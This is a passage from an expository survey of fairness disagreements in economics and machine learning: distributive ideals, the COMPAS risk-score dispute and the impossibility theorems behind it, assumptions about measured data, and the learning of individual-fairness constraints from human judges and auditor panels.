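The studies differ in both participants and methods, so the table cannot show how much each affects the estimates. But the 2007 model had to assign every student to one of three ideals, whereas a third of Harrs and Sterba's respondents fitted none. In *Just Cheap Talk?*, Hufe and Weishaar (2025) also find that most people take intermediate positions and that few are strict egalitarians or libertarians. They report that high stakes hardly affect the measurements, which gives some support to surveys that use hypothetical choices.

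The categories also combine things that people distinguish. An earlier version of the 2007 paper, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2005), called the random rate of return "talent". But NHH's *The talent paradox* (2026) describes a survey in which Americans accepted inequality from talent more readily than inequality from luck, even after the researchers accounted for beliefs about what people can control. Yusof and Sartor find that Americans are also more accepting of "market luck", such as happening to have a skill that buyers want, than of pure chance. The students' views about a random multiplier may therefore be weak evidence of their views on talented people's salaries.

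The spectator experiments have the opposite problem, because productivity depends on both effort and talent. A liberal egalitarian who regards talent as luck might split the money equally and be misclassified as an egalitarian.

Uncertainty about the facts can also make it hard to tell which ideal a person holds. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden (2022), in *Fairness and limited information*, show that meritocrats often act like egalitarians if they ignore evidence about a particular case, and like libertarians if they ignore how common luck is in general.

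Business students may also be unusual. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) find that MBA students are less likely than other Americans to be strict meritocrats and respond far more strongly to the cost of redistribution. The 2007 experiment could not have detected the difference in response to cost, because the total stayed the same however the money was divided.

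### From a headcount to a decision

Even a perfect estimate of the mix would not determine how to divide the 1,000 in the earlier example. With the 2007 shares, person 1 gets 500 if we follow the largest group, 667 if we follow the median student, and about 619 if we average the three fair shares weighted by their support. The estimate gives no reason to prefer one rule over the others. Someone who thinks there is a right answer about fairness could reject all three, since a popular view can be wrong.

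The policies people want depend on what they think causes inequality as well as on their fairness ideal. In Harrs and Sterba's study, egalitarians supported redistribution more than libertarians did by 0.88 standard deviations, compared with a gap of 0.46 between the highest and lowest income groups. But meritocrats who attributed inequality mainly to luck were as supportive as egalitarians, and those who attributed it to merit were at least as opposed as libertarians. The pattern also held among 10,366 people in five European countries. Citizens of two countries with identical shares of each ideal could therefore want very different taxes because they disagree about the causes of inequality.

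Almås and colleagues suggest a way to use the ideals without knowing how many people hold each one. Economists can measure how far actual incomes are from the fair incomes under each ideal, then check whether the measures agree. If person 1 gets 900 instead of 800, the result is further from the fair share under all three ideals, so unfairness rises under each of them. If person 1 gets 600 instead of 800, the result is fairer under the two egalitarian ideals but not under the libertarian one. This method applies Sen's intersection ranking to income data, and it sometimes gives a clear answer. In Norway, unfairness rose between 1986 and 2005 on every measure the researchers considered relevant.

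When the measures give different results, policymakers have to choose one. Almås and colleagues say policymakers could follow either the majority's view or their own. They would also have to decide which facts in the data count as merit. Most people may accept that longer hours justify higher pay, but even meritocrats can disagree about whether a graduate deserves higher pay if their education owes much to having educated parents.

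## Risk scores and rival assumptions about what the data measure

Two people can agree on which facts should affect a decision and still disagree about whether the data record those facts accurately. This often happens with risk scores, which estimate how likely someone is to, for example, default on a loan or commit another crime. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a program that several US jurisdictions have used to inform decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Its critics and defenders judged it by fairness criteria that turned out to be incompatible.

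### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014 and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years, as described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. It counted every score above 4 as higher risk. The percentages in the table come from its published counts.

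| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Higher-risk rating | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Higher-risk rating, among those with no new arrest | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Low-risk rating, among those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk rating | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica objected that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that built COMPAS, replied that the rating meant about the same thing for both groups, as the last row suggests. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended COMPAS in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They found that it was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

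Both criteria are reasonable. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and that likelihood should be the same whatever the defendant's race. A defendant who will not reoffend wants a low chance of a high score, and that chance should not depend on race either. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, attribute the debate's bitterness partly to a lack of clarity about how people were assessing fairness. Clearer definitions might have reduced it, but they could not have given both sides what they wanted.

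### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose a score flags some people as high risk. Its predictive value is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Its false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it flags, and its true positive rate is the share of reoffenders it flags. A group's base rate is the share of its members who reoffend.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a formula that connects these four numbers. In a group of n people with base rate p and true positive rate t, the score correctly flags tpn people. If the predictive value is v, those people are a fraction v of everyone flagged, so the score wrongly flags tpn(1 − v)/v others. Dividing by the (1 − p)n people who do not reoffend gives

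false positive rate = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

If two groups have the same t and v but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the score never flags anyone wrongly. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50 and 20 percent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Others flagged | 100 | 40 |
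| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A designer can equalise any two of the three rates between the groups by letting the third differ. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 5 percent at the same predictive value would mean flagging only 100 of its 500 reoffenders. Raising group B's rate to 20 percent instead is impossible, because even flagging all 200 of its reoffenders would allow only 50 wrong flags, a false positive rate of 6.25 percent. If both groups had a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent, flagged people would have an 80 percent chance of reoffending in group A but only 50 percent in group B.

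Chouldechova calculates that equalising COMPAS's false positive rates across racial groups, while keeping the predictive values equal, would mean missing about 70 percent of Black reoffenders. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to let the predictive values differ, perhaps by using a different cutoff for each group. But a judge who knows about the difference would then have a reason to treat people with the same rating differently according to race.

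Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They require calibration in each group, and also that reoffenders have the same average score, y, in both groups and non-reoffenders the same average score, x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

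py + (1 − p)x = p, which means (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

If the base rates differ, this holds for both groups only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. The three conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem covers estimates by human judges as well as by software.

These theorems date from 2016 and 2017 and still hold, but later work has given reasons for preferring one criterion to another. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) rejects equal error rates as a test of risk scores and instead proposes calibration in each group and an equal ability to rank people. Equal ranking ability means that the chance of a randomly chosen reoffender outscoring a randomly chosen non-reoffender from the same group is the same for both groups. These two conditions can both hold even when base rates differ. Using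 a similar measure of ranking, ProPublica found that COMPAS ranked about 62 percent of pairs correctly for both races.

This argument is good if a score is only supposed to inform, but weaker if a high score brings a penalty. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives the minimum sentence for a low score and the maximum for a high one. If the two sentences were a year apart, the error rates in ProPublica's data would give Black defendants who were not going to reoffend sentences an average of 2.6 months longer than those of their white counterparts. If a high score brought extra support instead of a longer sentence, the same error rates would benefit them.

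### Three spaces and two assumptions

All the criteria so far treat a new arrest as proof that a person reoffended, and the absence of one as proof that they did not. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that disputes about fair algorithms often come from unstated assumptions like this one. Their model uses three spaces to separate what a decision-maker wants to know from what the data contain. Each space is a set of points with a measure of the distance between them.

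| Space | What it represents | Example from college admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Construct space | The traits on which the decision should depend | Grit, or perseverance towards a goal |
| Observed space | The measurements that are available | A score on a questionnaire about grit |
| Decision space | The possible decisions | Predicted performance, or admission and rejection |

Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so a designer has to make an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two, which they call worldviews.

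- **What you see is what you get.** The data reflect the truth. Formally, the distance between any two people in the observed space is within some small ε of their distance in the construct space.
- **We're all equal.** Groups are alike in the underlying trait. Formally, the average distance that members of one group would have to move in the construct space to match the other group's distribution is less than some small ε.

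The assumption of equal groups restricts only the overall distributions, so individuals can still differ. It doesn't restrict how accurate the data are, so both assumptions can hold if the groups look alike in the data. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that the assumptions contradict each other when the data show a difference between groups, which is when people tend to argue about fairness.

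The model takes two viewpoints on fairness as input, whereas a model built on a single criterion, such as equal error rates, fixes one. Friedler and colleagues want designers to state which assumption they are making so that others can dispute it, but they do not offer a rule for combining the two viewpoints.

### What each assumption permits

If the data accurately reflect applicants' traits, a college can treat similar people similarly, and therefore fairly, by giving similar decisions to applicants with similar data. It can't guarantee this with yes-or-no decisions, though, because two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

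If groups are alike in the underlying trait, the college can instead give each group similar decisions overall, for example by admitting the same share of each. Friedler and colleagues prove that this avoids discrimination, however biased the data are. Discrimination here means that the decisions distort differences in the trait between groups much more than differences within groups.

Each procedure can select the wrong person if the other assumption is true. Suppose a college has one place left and two applicants, one from group 1 who scored 68 on the entrance test and one from group 2 who scored 62. Group 1's average score is 10 points higher. If the test is accurate, the first applicant is stronger, but adjusting the scores to equalize the group averages would give the place to the second. If the groups have the same average ability and the test lowers every group 2 score by 10 points,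 the second applicant's true level is 72, but the unadjusted scores would give the place to the first.

Both assumptions may be false. If the real gap between the groups is 4 points and the test exaggerates it to 10, unadjusted scores put everyone in group 2 at a 6-point disadvantage, and adjusting the scores until the averages match puts everyone in group 1 at a 4-point disadvantage. Neither procedure is fair in this case, and the college can't tell from the scores alone that both assumptions are false.

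The assumption that groups are equal can also express a value judgment. An admissions office may believe that the groups differ in academic achievement but attribute the gap to circumstances that applicants could not control, such as the quality of their schools. It might then treat the groups as equal in admissions. Friedler and colleagues use the same axiom for both interpretations because the mathematics is identical. Proof that one group has learned less would refute the claim that the groups are in fact equal, but it would not refute the view that the college should compensate for bad schools.

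### Between the two assumptions

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, use the same model to compare statistical criteria. They want to avoid what they call disparity amplification, which occurs when decisions differ more between two groups than the underlying trait does. For each assumption, they look for a criterion that rules out amplification but still permits a perfectly accurate predictive model.

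If the groups are alike, the right criterion is demographic parity, under which the score flags the same share of each group. If the data are accurate, the right criterion is equalized odds, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. Equal predictive values don't prevent a model from amplifying disparities under either assumption, because a model whose output depends on little besides a person's group can have them.

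Given this result, at least part of the COMPAS dispute is about principles, not assumptions about data. Someone who trusts the arrest records and wants to avoid amplifying disparities should favour ProPublica's criterion over Northpointe's. In ProPublica's data, the groups differ by 12 percentage points in new arrests and by 24 points in higher-risk ratings. So even if the arrest records are accurate, COMPAS amplified the disparity at the cutoff for a higher-risk rating. Someone who thinks the records exaggerate the difference has a stronger complaint. Northpointe's defenders need a different principle, such as giving judges accurate information about each defendant.

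The two sides also saw the data differently. *ACROCPoLis* (Aler Tubella, Coelho Mollo and colleagues, 2023) compares how each described the case. Both acknowledged existing inequalities, but the effect of racism on arrest and conviction rates mattered much more in ProPublica's account. Northpointe's account emphasised courts' limited resources and need to process cases quickly.

Yeom and Tschantz think neither extreme assumption is likely to be true in practice. They introduce a number, α, between 0 and 1, for the fraction of the observed gap that is real. Their test then requires

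gap in decisions ≤ α × gap in the data.

At α = 0, this is demographic parity. At α = 1, it is a weaker version of equalized odds that restricts only the overall gap.

In the earlier example, the base rates of groups A and B differ by 30 points. The score flags 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, also a 30-point gap, so it passes the test only at α = 1, when the whole observed gap in base rates is real. If half of that gap is real, the flagged shares may differ by at most 15 points.

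The consequences of a wrong α depend on the direction of the error. If the true value is 0.5 and the designer uses 0, no model can be right more than 92.5 percent of the time, averaged over the two groups. If the designer uses 1, the model may produce twice the disparity that the underlying trait would justify. A designer who is unsure of α therefore has to decide which mistake would be worse, and equally uncertain people can disagree about that.

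Passing the test also doesn't show that a model is fair. Suppose half of each group will reoffend, and a model classifies everyone correctly in one group and everyone incorrectly in the other. It flags half of each group, so there is no gap to detect.

### Beliefs about the facts a score uses

Yeom and Tschantz suggest setting α through social research and public dialogue, which assumes people with different views could come to agree on it. A survey offers some evidence on why they disagree. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 Americans whether a program like COMPAS could fairly use ten kinds of information to help decide who gets bail. The table shows some of the answers from the 196 respondents recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The remaining answers were neutral.

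| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

Respondents also rated each kind of information on eight properties. They judged whether it was reliable, relevant, private and under the defendant's control, and whether it could cause the defendant to break bail conditions. They also judged whether using it could create a vicious cycle or harm legally protected groups, and whether belonging to such a group could cause it. They agreed least on the properties that involve cause and effect, especially the two about protected groups.

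The researchers then trained one simple statistical model to predict each fairness judgment from that person's eight ratings. It was right 88 percent of the time for the online workers and 87 percent for a more representative sample. Always guessing the majority's answer for each kind of information would be right about 72 percent of the time for the online workers. Since one model worked for most people, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that respondents weighed the properties in similar ways and disagreed mainly about which information had those properties. They hope that better data on the properties could bring people's fairness judgments closer together.

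This would fit the finding that meritocrats want very different taxes depending on whether they attribute inequality to luck or merit. But the ratings may partly reflect moral views. Relevance was by far the strongest predictor, and someone who thinks it wrong to deny bail because of a defendant's friends may call information about those friends irrelevant for the same reason. People may also decide that a practice is unfair and then rate its properties to match. The researchers found that asking about fairness barely changed the overall distribution of ratings, but this can't show how any individual reached a judgment.

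The survey also does not settle the central question about COMPAS, because it covered which inputs a program may use, not which errors should be equal. Two people could agree on every input and still disagree about whether ProPublica or Northpointe was right.

### How far evidence could settle the dispute

For sentencing, the relevant trait is whether someone will commit another crime, but police never find out about many crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If police never arrest the wrong person, the recorded rate of reoffending is the real rate multiplied by the share of reoffenders they catch. The table shows four situations that would each produce the recorded rates of 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B.

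| Share of reoffenders caught in A and B | Real reoffending rates | Real gap | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | 50% and 20% | 30 points | 1 |
| 100% and 50% | 50% and 40% | 10 points | 0.33 |
| 100% and 40% | 50% and 50% | None | 0 |
| 80% and 80% | 62.5% and 25% | 37.5 points | 1.25 |

More arrest records of the same kind would not help anyone choose between these rows. In the last row, police are assumed to miss the same share of reoffenders in both groups, which makes the real gap larger than the recorded one. The intermediate assumptions, with α between 0 and 1, cannot represent that.

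Other evidence can make some rows more plausible than others. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that police arrest Black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans for the same crime, which counts against taking the records at face value. In education, Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African-American students. Such studies test the measuring process without observing the trait itself, but each relies on another measurement that people can also question, such as a survey in which people report their own crimes. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) describes construct spaces as unknowable. That seems right if knowledge requires direct observation, but several imperfect measures with different weaknesses can still narrow the range of reasonable estimates.

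If research showed that two groups really reoffend at the same rate, the criteria would no longer conflict in principle, because predictive values and both error rates can all be equal when base rates are equal. In practice, a designer would still have only the biased records for training and checking the score, and the base rates in those records would still differ.

Evidence is less useful when people disagree about which trait should matter. An admissions office might look for ability at the time of application or for the potential an applicant had at birth. Even with a perfect measure of ability at 18, an office looking for potential at birth would still have to estimate it. Friedler and colleagues connect this choice to the economist John Roemer's idea that people disagree about the age at which society should stop equalizing opportunities and start holding individuals responsible for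 their own choices. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses the two assumptions to explain why researchers define bias differently, and notes that they rarely resolve the ethical issues permanently.

It can also be unclear whether an intermediate α is an estimate or a compromise. If one side believes that the whole recorded gap is real and the other believes that none of it is, the midpoint is α = 0.5. Choosing the midpoint may be fair to both sides, but it is not evidence that half the gap is real. If a study later estimates that 90% of the gap is real, someone who accepted 0.5 as an estimate should revise it, while someone who accepted it as a compromise may feel entitled to keep it.

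## Classifiers trained on the judgments of people who disagree

Equal error rates and equal predictive values compare averages over groups, so a score can satisfy either and still treat two nearly identical people very differently. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed a criterion for individuals, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision have similar chances of each outcome. Applying it requires a measure of how similar any two people are, and later researchers have tried to get this from human judges, who often disagree.

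### One agreed distance

Let M(x) be the probabilities with which a classifier gives person x each possible decision, and let d(x, y) be a number from 0 to 1 for how much x and y differ in ways that matter to the task. Individual fairness requires, for every pair,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. For yes-or-no decisions, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70 percent chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 60 and 80 percent.

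Many classifiers meet this requirement, including one that gives everybody the same chance. Dwork and colleagues look for the one that best serves the decision-maker's goals. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find it efficiently.

The mathematics works with any distance, so the fairness of the result depends mostly on which one is chosen. If d puts applicants from poor neighbourhoods far from others with the same repayment record, the inequality allows the lender to refuse them while accepting the others. Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to the distance "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework". They imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. But two fair-minded experts may give a regulator different distances, and the model can use only one.

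### Asking arbiters for distances

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) shows how to learn the distance between people from human arbiters, who can often recognise similarity without being able to define it. An arbiter answers many easy questions, such as whether A is more like B or C, and a few hard ones that require a numerical answer.

The method relies on underestimating distances, which is safe because it only makes the fairness requirement stricter. If a reference person is 0.3 from x and 0.5 from y, x and y must be at least 0.2 apart, so a classifier can allow a gap of 0.2 without asking the arbiter about that pair. By answering the easy questions, the arbiter ranks everyone by distance from the reference person. A few numerical answers are then enough to estimate all the distances in that ranking. Using several reference people gives better estimates than using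 one.

Ilvento's main results assume a single arbiter or several who always agree. For small disagreements, Ilvento suggests using the smallest distance that any arbiter gives for a pair. This satisfies every arbiter but lets the strictest one decide each case.

Ilvento treats strong disagreement as "a feature, not a bug" and would worry about a system that never encountered any. Arbiters may disagree because one knows more about a particular group of applicants, because the data contain an error, or because society has no shared view of who is similar. The first two causes call for discussion or correction. For the third, Ilvento suggests that a fair procedure may be a better goal than fair outcomes. An argument about two actual applicants may be easier to settle than one about principles, but Ilvento gives no rule for what to do when discussion fails.

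Some recent work still assumes a single true distance. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn it from easy questions alone and allow for mistakes. In their model, the probability that a judge calls A closer to B than to C is

e^(d²(A, C)) / (e^(d²(A, B)) + e^(d²(A, C))).

Olson and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the true distance as the data grow, if the answers follow this model and some technical conditions hold. But if 60 percent of judges are certain that A is closer to B, and 40 percent are certain that A is closer to C, the formula fits their answers with squared distances that differ by only about 0.4, exactly as it would if every judge were unsure.

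*Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) keeps more of the disagreement by modeling each participant's 1-to-7 fairness ratings as a weighted mix of several fairness notions, plus some noise. Each participant has their own weights, so two participants can give different ratings without either being mistaken.

### Turning judgments about pairs into constraints

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, ask judges to compare pairs of people instead of using a distance between them. For each pair, a judge chooses one of four answers: the two must get the same treatment, the first must do at least as well as the second, the reverse, or there is no constraint. A judge's answers need not be consistent with each other or with those of other judges.

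Let p(i) be person i's chance of a favourable decision, and let wᵢⱼ be the share of judges who say that j must do at least as well as i. Training then looks for the classifier with the fewest errors such that

p(i) − p(j) ≤ γ + eᵢⱼ for every ordered pair, and

Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ / m ≤ η,

where m is the number of ordered pairs shown to the judges. The designer sets γ, the gap that anyone may have to tolerate, and η, a budget for larger violations. The number eᵢⱼ, which cannot be negative, is the part of a gap that exceeds γ. A violation uses up more of the budget when more judges object to it.

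The algorithm works like a game between two players. One picks the classifier with the lowest total of errors and penalties for violations, and the other raises the penalties on the constraints that the classifier violates most. Over many rounds, the average of the classifiers comes as close as the designer likes to the lowest possible error, with violations only slightly above the limits. This guarantee assumes a routine that can solve ordinary classification problems, but in practice Jung and colleagues use a heuristic instead. They also prove that, with enough people and pairs in the sample, violations will be about as common in the wider population as in the sample.

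Jung and colleagues tried the method on 43 undergraduates, using ProPublica's COMPAS data. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants, without learning who had reoffended, and marked the pairs they thought deserved equal treatment. The students marked 1,432 pairs, about two-thirds of those they saw.

Some students' constraints allowed large reductions in unfairness for a small loss of accuracy. Others allowed no better trade-off than mixing the most accurate classifier with random guesses. The number of constraints explained only part of this variation. Among students who marked about 16 pairs, error rates still differed by up to nearly 8 percentage points at a tolerance of 0.3.

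When Jung and colleagues pooled all the constraints, they could reach the lowest possible error while violating the constraints by about 25 percent on average. They take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. The result is encouraging for accuracy, but the budget lets the algorithm ignore the judgments that fit the data worst, which a judge may have made because the data seemed unfair. The study also provides little evidence about direct disagreement, because the data contain about 17 million possible pairs and it is unlikely that any two students judged the same one.

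Jung and colleagues assume that people can often recognise unfairness in a case without being able to define it. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), participants instead define fairness themselves, first in their own words and then as measurable criteria. Their criteria can still conflict.

### How many objections should count

Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, use a panel of judges, whom they call auditors, to check a classifier while it is in use. Auditor i objects to a pair if

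p(x) − p(y) > dᵢ(x, y) + s,

where dᵢ is a distance that the auditor may be unable to state and s is a small allowance. The panel objects if at least a share q of its members do. With q at or below one divided by the number of auditors, any single objection counts, and with q = 1 an objection has to be unanimous.

Suppose a classifier gives A, B and C scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Two of three judges say that A and B must be treated alike, and the third says the same of B and C. The table shows the scores after the smallest adjustment that satisfies the panel.

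| Objections needed | Who must be treated alike | Scores of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| One | A, B and C | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Two | A and B | (0.65, 0.65, 0.2) |
| Three | Nobody | (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) |

If one objection is enough, A and C get the same score, although no judge asked for that. The judgments are identical in all three rows, so the differences come from the combining rule.

Jung and colleagues' budget also contains a less visible combining rule. With γ = 0 and six ordered pairs, the original scores use 0.05 of the budget. If the designer allows only 0.025, the majority's scores (0.65, 0.65, 0.2) and the scores (0.65, 0.5, 0.35), which halve both of the disputed gaps, are both just within the limit. The algorithm picks whichever acceptable scores make the fewest errors, so whether the third judge gets any concession may depend on the data.

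Majority rule can also impose a result that only one judge supports. Suppose the second judge also wants B and C treated alike. Both ties now have two votes, so all three people must get the same score, though only the second judge holds that view. This happens because the panel decides each pair separately, which is also why cycles can arise when people vote on principles.

Bechavod and Roth prove that, for any given pair, the panel always decides as one particular auditor would. If three auditors would allow gaps of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, the panel's limit is 0.05 under a single-objection rule, 0.10 under a majority rule and 0.30 under a unanimity rule. The deciding auditor can change from pair to pair, so the panel's overall standard may not match any one member's.

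*Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) extends this result to every rule under which an objection from one more member can never cancel the panel's objection. For example, a panel of five could object whenever its third member does or at least four members do. This lets a designer give some auditors more power, such as a veto for someone who represents the people affected.

Bechavod also points out that auditors without a veto generally have to report all their objections. If two of three auditors object to the same pair, but each reports only another pair they object to, the panel misses an objection that a majority shares.

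### Learning from objections over time

In Bechavod and Roth's setting, a lender faces a new group of applicants and possibly a new panel in each round. The lender learns whether applicants would have repaid only if it approves them, so it doesn't find out which refusals were mistaken. When the panel objects to how a pair of applicants was treated, the algorithm adds invented training examples in which the favoured applicant should be refused and the other approved. This pushes later classifiers to treat such applicants more alike.

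Bechavod's improved algorithm limits both errors and unfairness. If the lender eventually learns how every case turned out, the number of rounds with a violation grows no faster than T^(3/4), where T is the total number of rounds. The upper bound on the share of rounds with a violation therefore falls tenfold when T grows 10,000-fold. If the lender sees outcomes only for approved applicants, the number grows no faster than T^(5/6), and T must grow a million-fold for the same tenfold drop.

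The accuracy guarantee limits the lender's errors only relative to those of the best fixed policy that no panel would have objected to under a slightly stricter allowance. If a single auditor's objection counts and the auditors disagree widely, the only such policies may be ones that treat almost everyone the same. The algorithm could then meet its guarantee and still predict repayment badly.

### The price of satisfying several standards

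In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) calculates how far a classifier's scores have to move to satisfy one standard or several. Suppose four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One standard allows the first two scores to differ by at most 1/6, and likewise the last two. Another sets the same limit for the middle two. Either standard alone can be met without changing any score by more than 1/12. Meeting both limits the gap between the first and last scores to 1/2, so at least one of those two scores has to change by 1/4 or more, at least three times as much.

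With n people, satisfying every standard can take up to n − 1 times as much movement as satisfying the most demanding one alone. This worst case occurs when the standards link people into a long chain. The factor is smaller if judges tolerate small differences. For example, if every permitted gap is at least 0.05, the factor cannot exceed 19, however many people there are.

Shah also asked 30 Black and 30 white Americans to each judge whether the gap in risk scores was acceptable for 200 pairs of similar COMPAS defendants. The typical Black respondent was equally likely to accept or reject a gap of about 0.039, and the typical white respondent a gap of about 0.063. The evidence that the groups really differ is weak, because by some of Shah's tests the difference could easily be due to chance.

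Respondents differed more within each group. On a stricter measure, the middle half of the Black respondents had limits between 0.020 and 0.100, and the middle half of the white respondents between 0.035 and 0.178. A designer who gives each community its median limit therefore overrules many of its members. Separate community standards also don't protect people from unequal treatment across communities. A classifier could score everyone in one community 0 and everyone in the other 1 without violating either standard.

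Shah then trained classifiers with different limits and tested them all against the two medians.

| Training | Accuracy | Violation rate | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0.10 for both groups | 68.1% | 22.1% | 0.211 |
| Limits of 0.039 and 0.063 | 67.2% | 3.4% | 0.218 |
| Limit of 0.039 for both groups | 66.6% | 1.9% | 0.222 |
| First classifier, with all scores moved towards 0.5 | 68.1% | 0.0% | 0.244 |

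Brier loss is the average squared difference between the score and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Using the respondents' limits cut violations by about 85 percent and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But Shah measured similarity in this test partly by COMPAS scores that the people judging similarity had not seen. The table therefore shows only the loss in performance from enforcing the numerical limits, not from enforcing everything the participants considered fair.

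For the last row, Shah moved every score nine-tenths of the way to 0.5, which removed all the violations without changing any decision. Scores of 0.7 and 0.4, for example, became 0.52 and 0.49. That gap is acceptable under both limits, but with a cutoff of 0.5 the two defendants still get opposite decisions. A rule about score gaps therefore protects people only if the exact scores matter, for instance because a judge reads them or because they set the odds in a lottery.

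### When the judges are biased

Ilvento assumes that arbiters have no explicit biases, but they may still have biases they do not notice. Bechavod and Roth use panels of auditors partly for this reason. People who would not trust any single auditor may find it easier to agree on a representative group.

Suppose each of three auditors has a 20 percent chance of objecting to a fair difference and a 20 percent chance of missing an unfair one. If their mistakes are independent, the panel's error rates depend on how many objections it requires to call a difference unfair.

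| Objections needed | Objects to a fair difference | Misses an unfair difference |
|---|---|---|
| One | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Two | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Three | 0.8% | 48.8% |

A majority rule halves both kinds of error. But if the auditors share a bias and always make the same mistakes, both rates stay at 20 percent under every rule. A panel therefore needs members whose biases differ, which is hard to check without already knowing which judgments are biased. The calculation also assumes that each difference really is fair or unfair. If the auditors hold different principles and no answer is correct, a majority rule only produces a compromise.

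The information shown to judges also matters. Jung and colleagues displayed each defendant's race, so a student who thought that police arrest minorities too readily could give less weight to minority defendants' criminal records. Shah left race off the profiles used to judge similarity, which makes it harder to favour one race but also prevents that correction. Ilvento suggests asking arbiters whether a sensitive fact should affect a particular judgment. If they say it should not, other arbiters can judge the same case without it, and a different judgment would be a sign of hidden bias.

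*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) tests the similarity rule instead of the person making the judgment. Participants see defendants whom a rule treats as very similar but who have very different risk scores. If participants think the difference is fair, the rule has probably missed something that matters to them. The study combines the answers into one score for each rule, so a rule that divides people sharply could score the same as one that leaves everyone unsure.

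Biased arrest records also make it harder to measure how much accuracy is lost to fairness constraints, because Jung and colleagues and Shah both check predictions against those records. If police arrest members of one group too readily, a judge who discounts that group's records may bring the scores closer to actual behaviour and still lower the measured accuracy. Part of the apparent loss would then come from errors in the records. A biased judge's constraints can also make predictions worse in ways that the same records hide.

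## Recommender systems and metric choice with several fairness claims

A classifier that judges people one at a time has to settle each disputed comparison when it makes a decision. A recommender system, which ranks items such as songs or loans for each user, keeps producing new lists, so a later list can satisfy a fairness claim that an earlier one did not. Some researchers have used this to combine claims that no single list could satisfy. Others work with ordinary classifiers and let the people affected weight several fairness metrics (criteria expressed as scores) or negotiate over them.

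### One metric for many claims

In *Algorithmic Fairness, Institutional Logics, and Social Choice*, Burke, Voida and colleagues object that research on fair machine learning usually optimises a system under one fairness metric fixed in advance. They think this poorly describes real organisations, where several groups make different kinds of fairness claims. Their example is Kiva, a non-profit website where people lend small sums to entrepreneurs, mostly in developing countries. Kiva wants every entrepreneur to have equitable access to capital, but there are at least three views of what that requires.

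- For an entrepreneur, it may mean that the best business plans come first.
- For the local organisations that mentor entrepreneurs, it may mean that each organisation's clients get funding at the same rate.
- For Kiva's global mission, it may mean giving priority to regions that lenders neglect.

If the best plans came from regions that already had plenty of money, a system that optimised only the first claim could score perfectly while sending all the money there. Everyone at Kiva values fairness, but that doesn't settle which particular version of it the software has to use.

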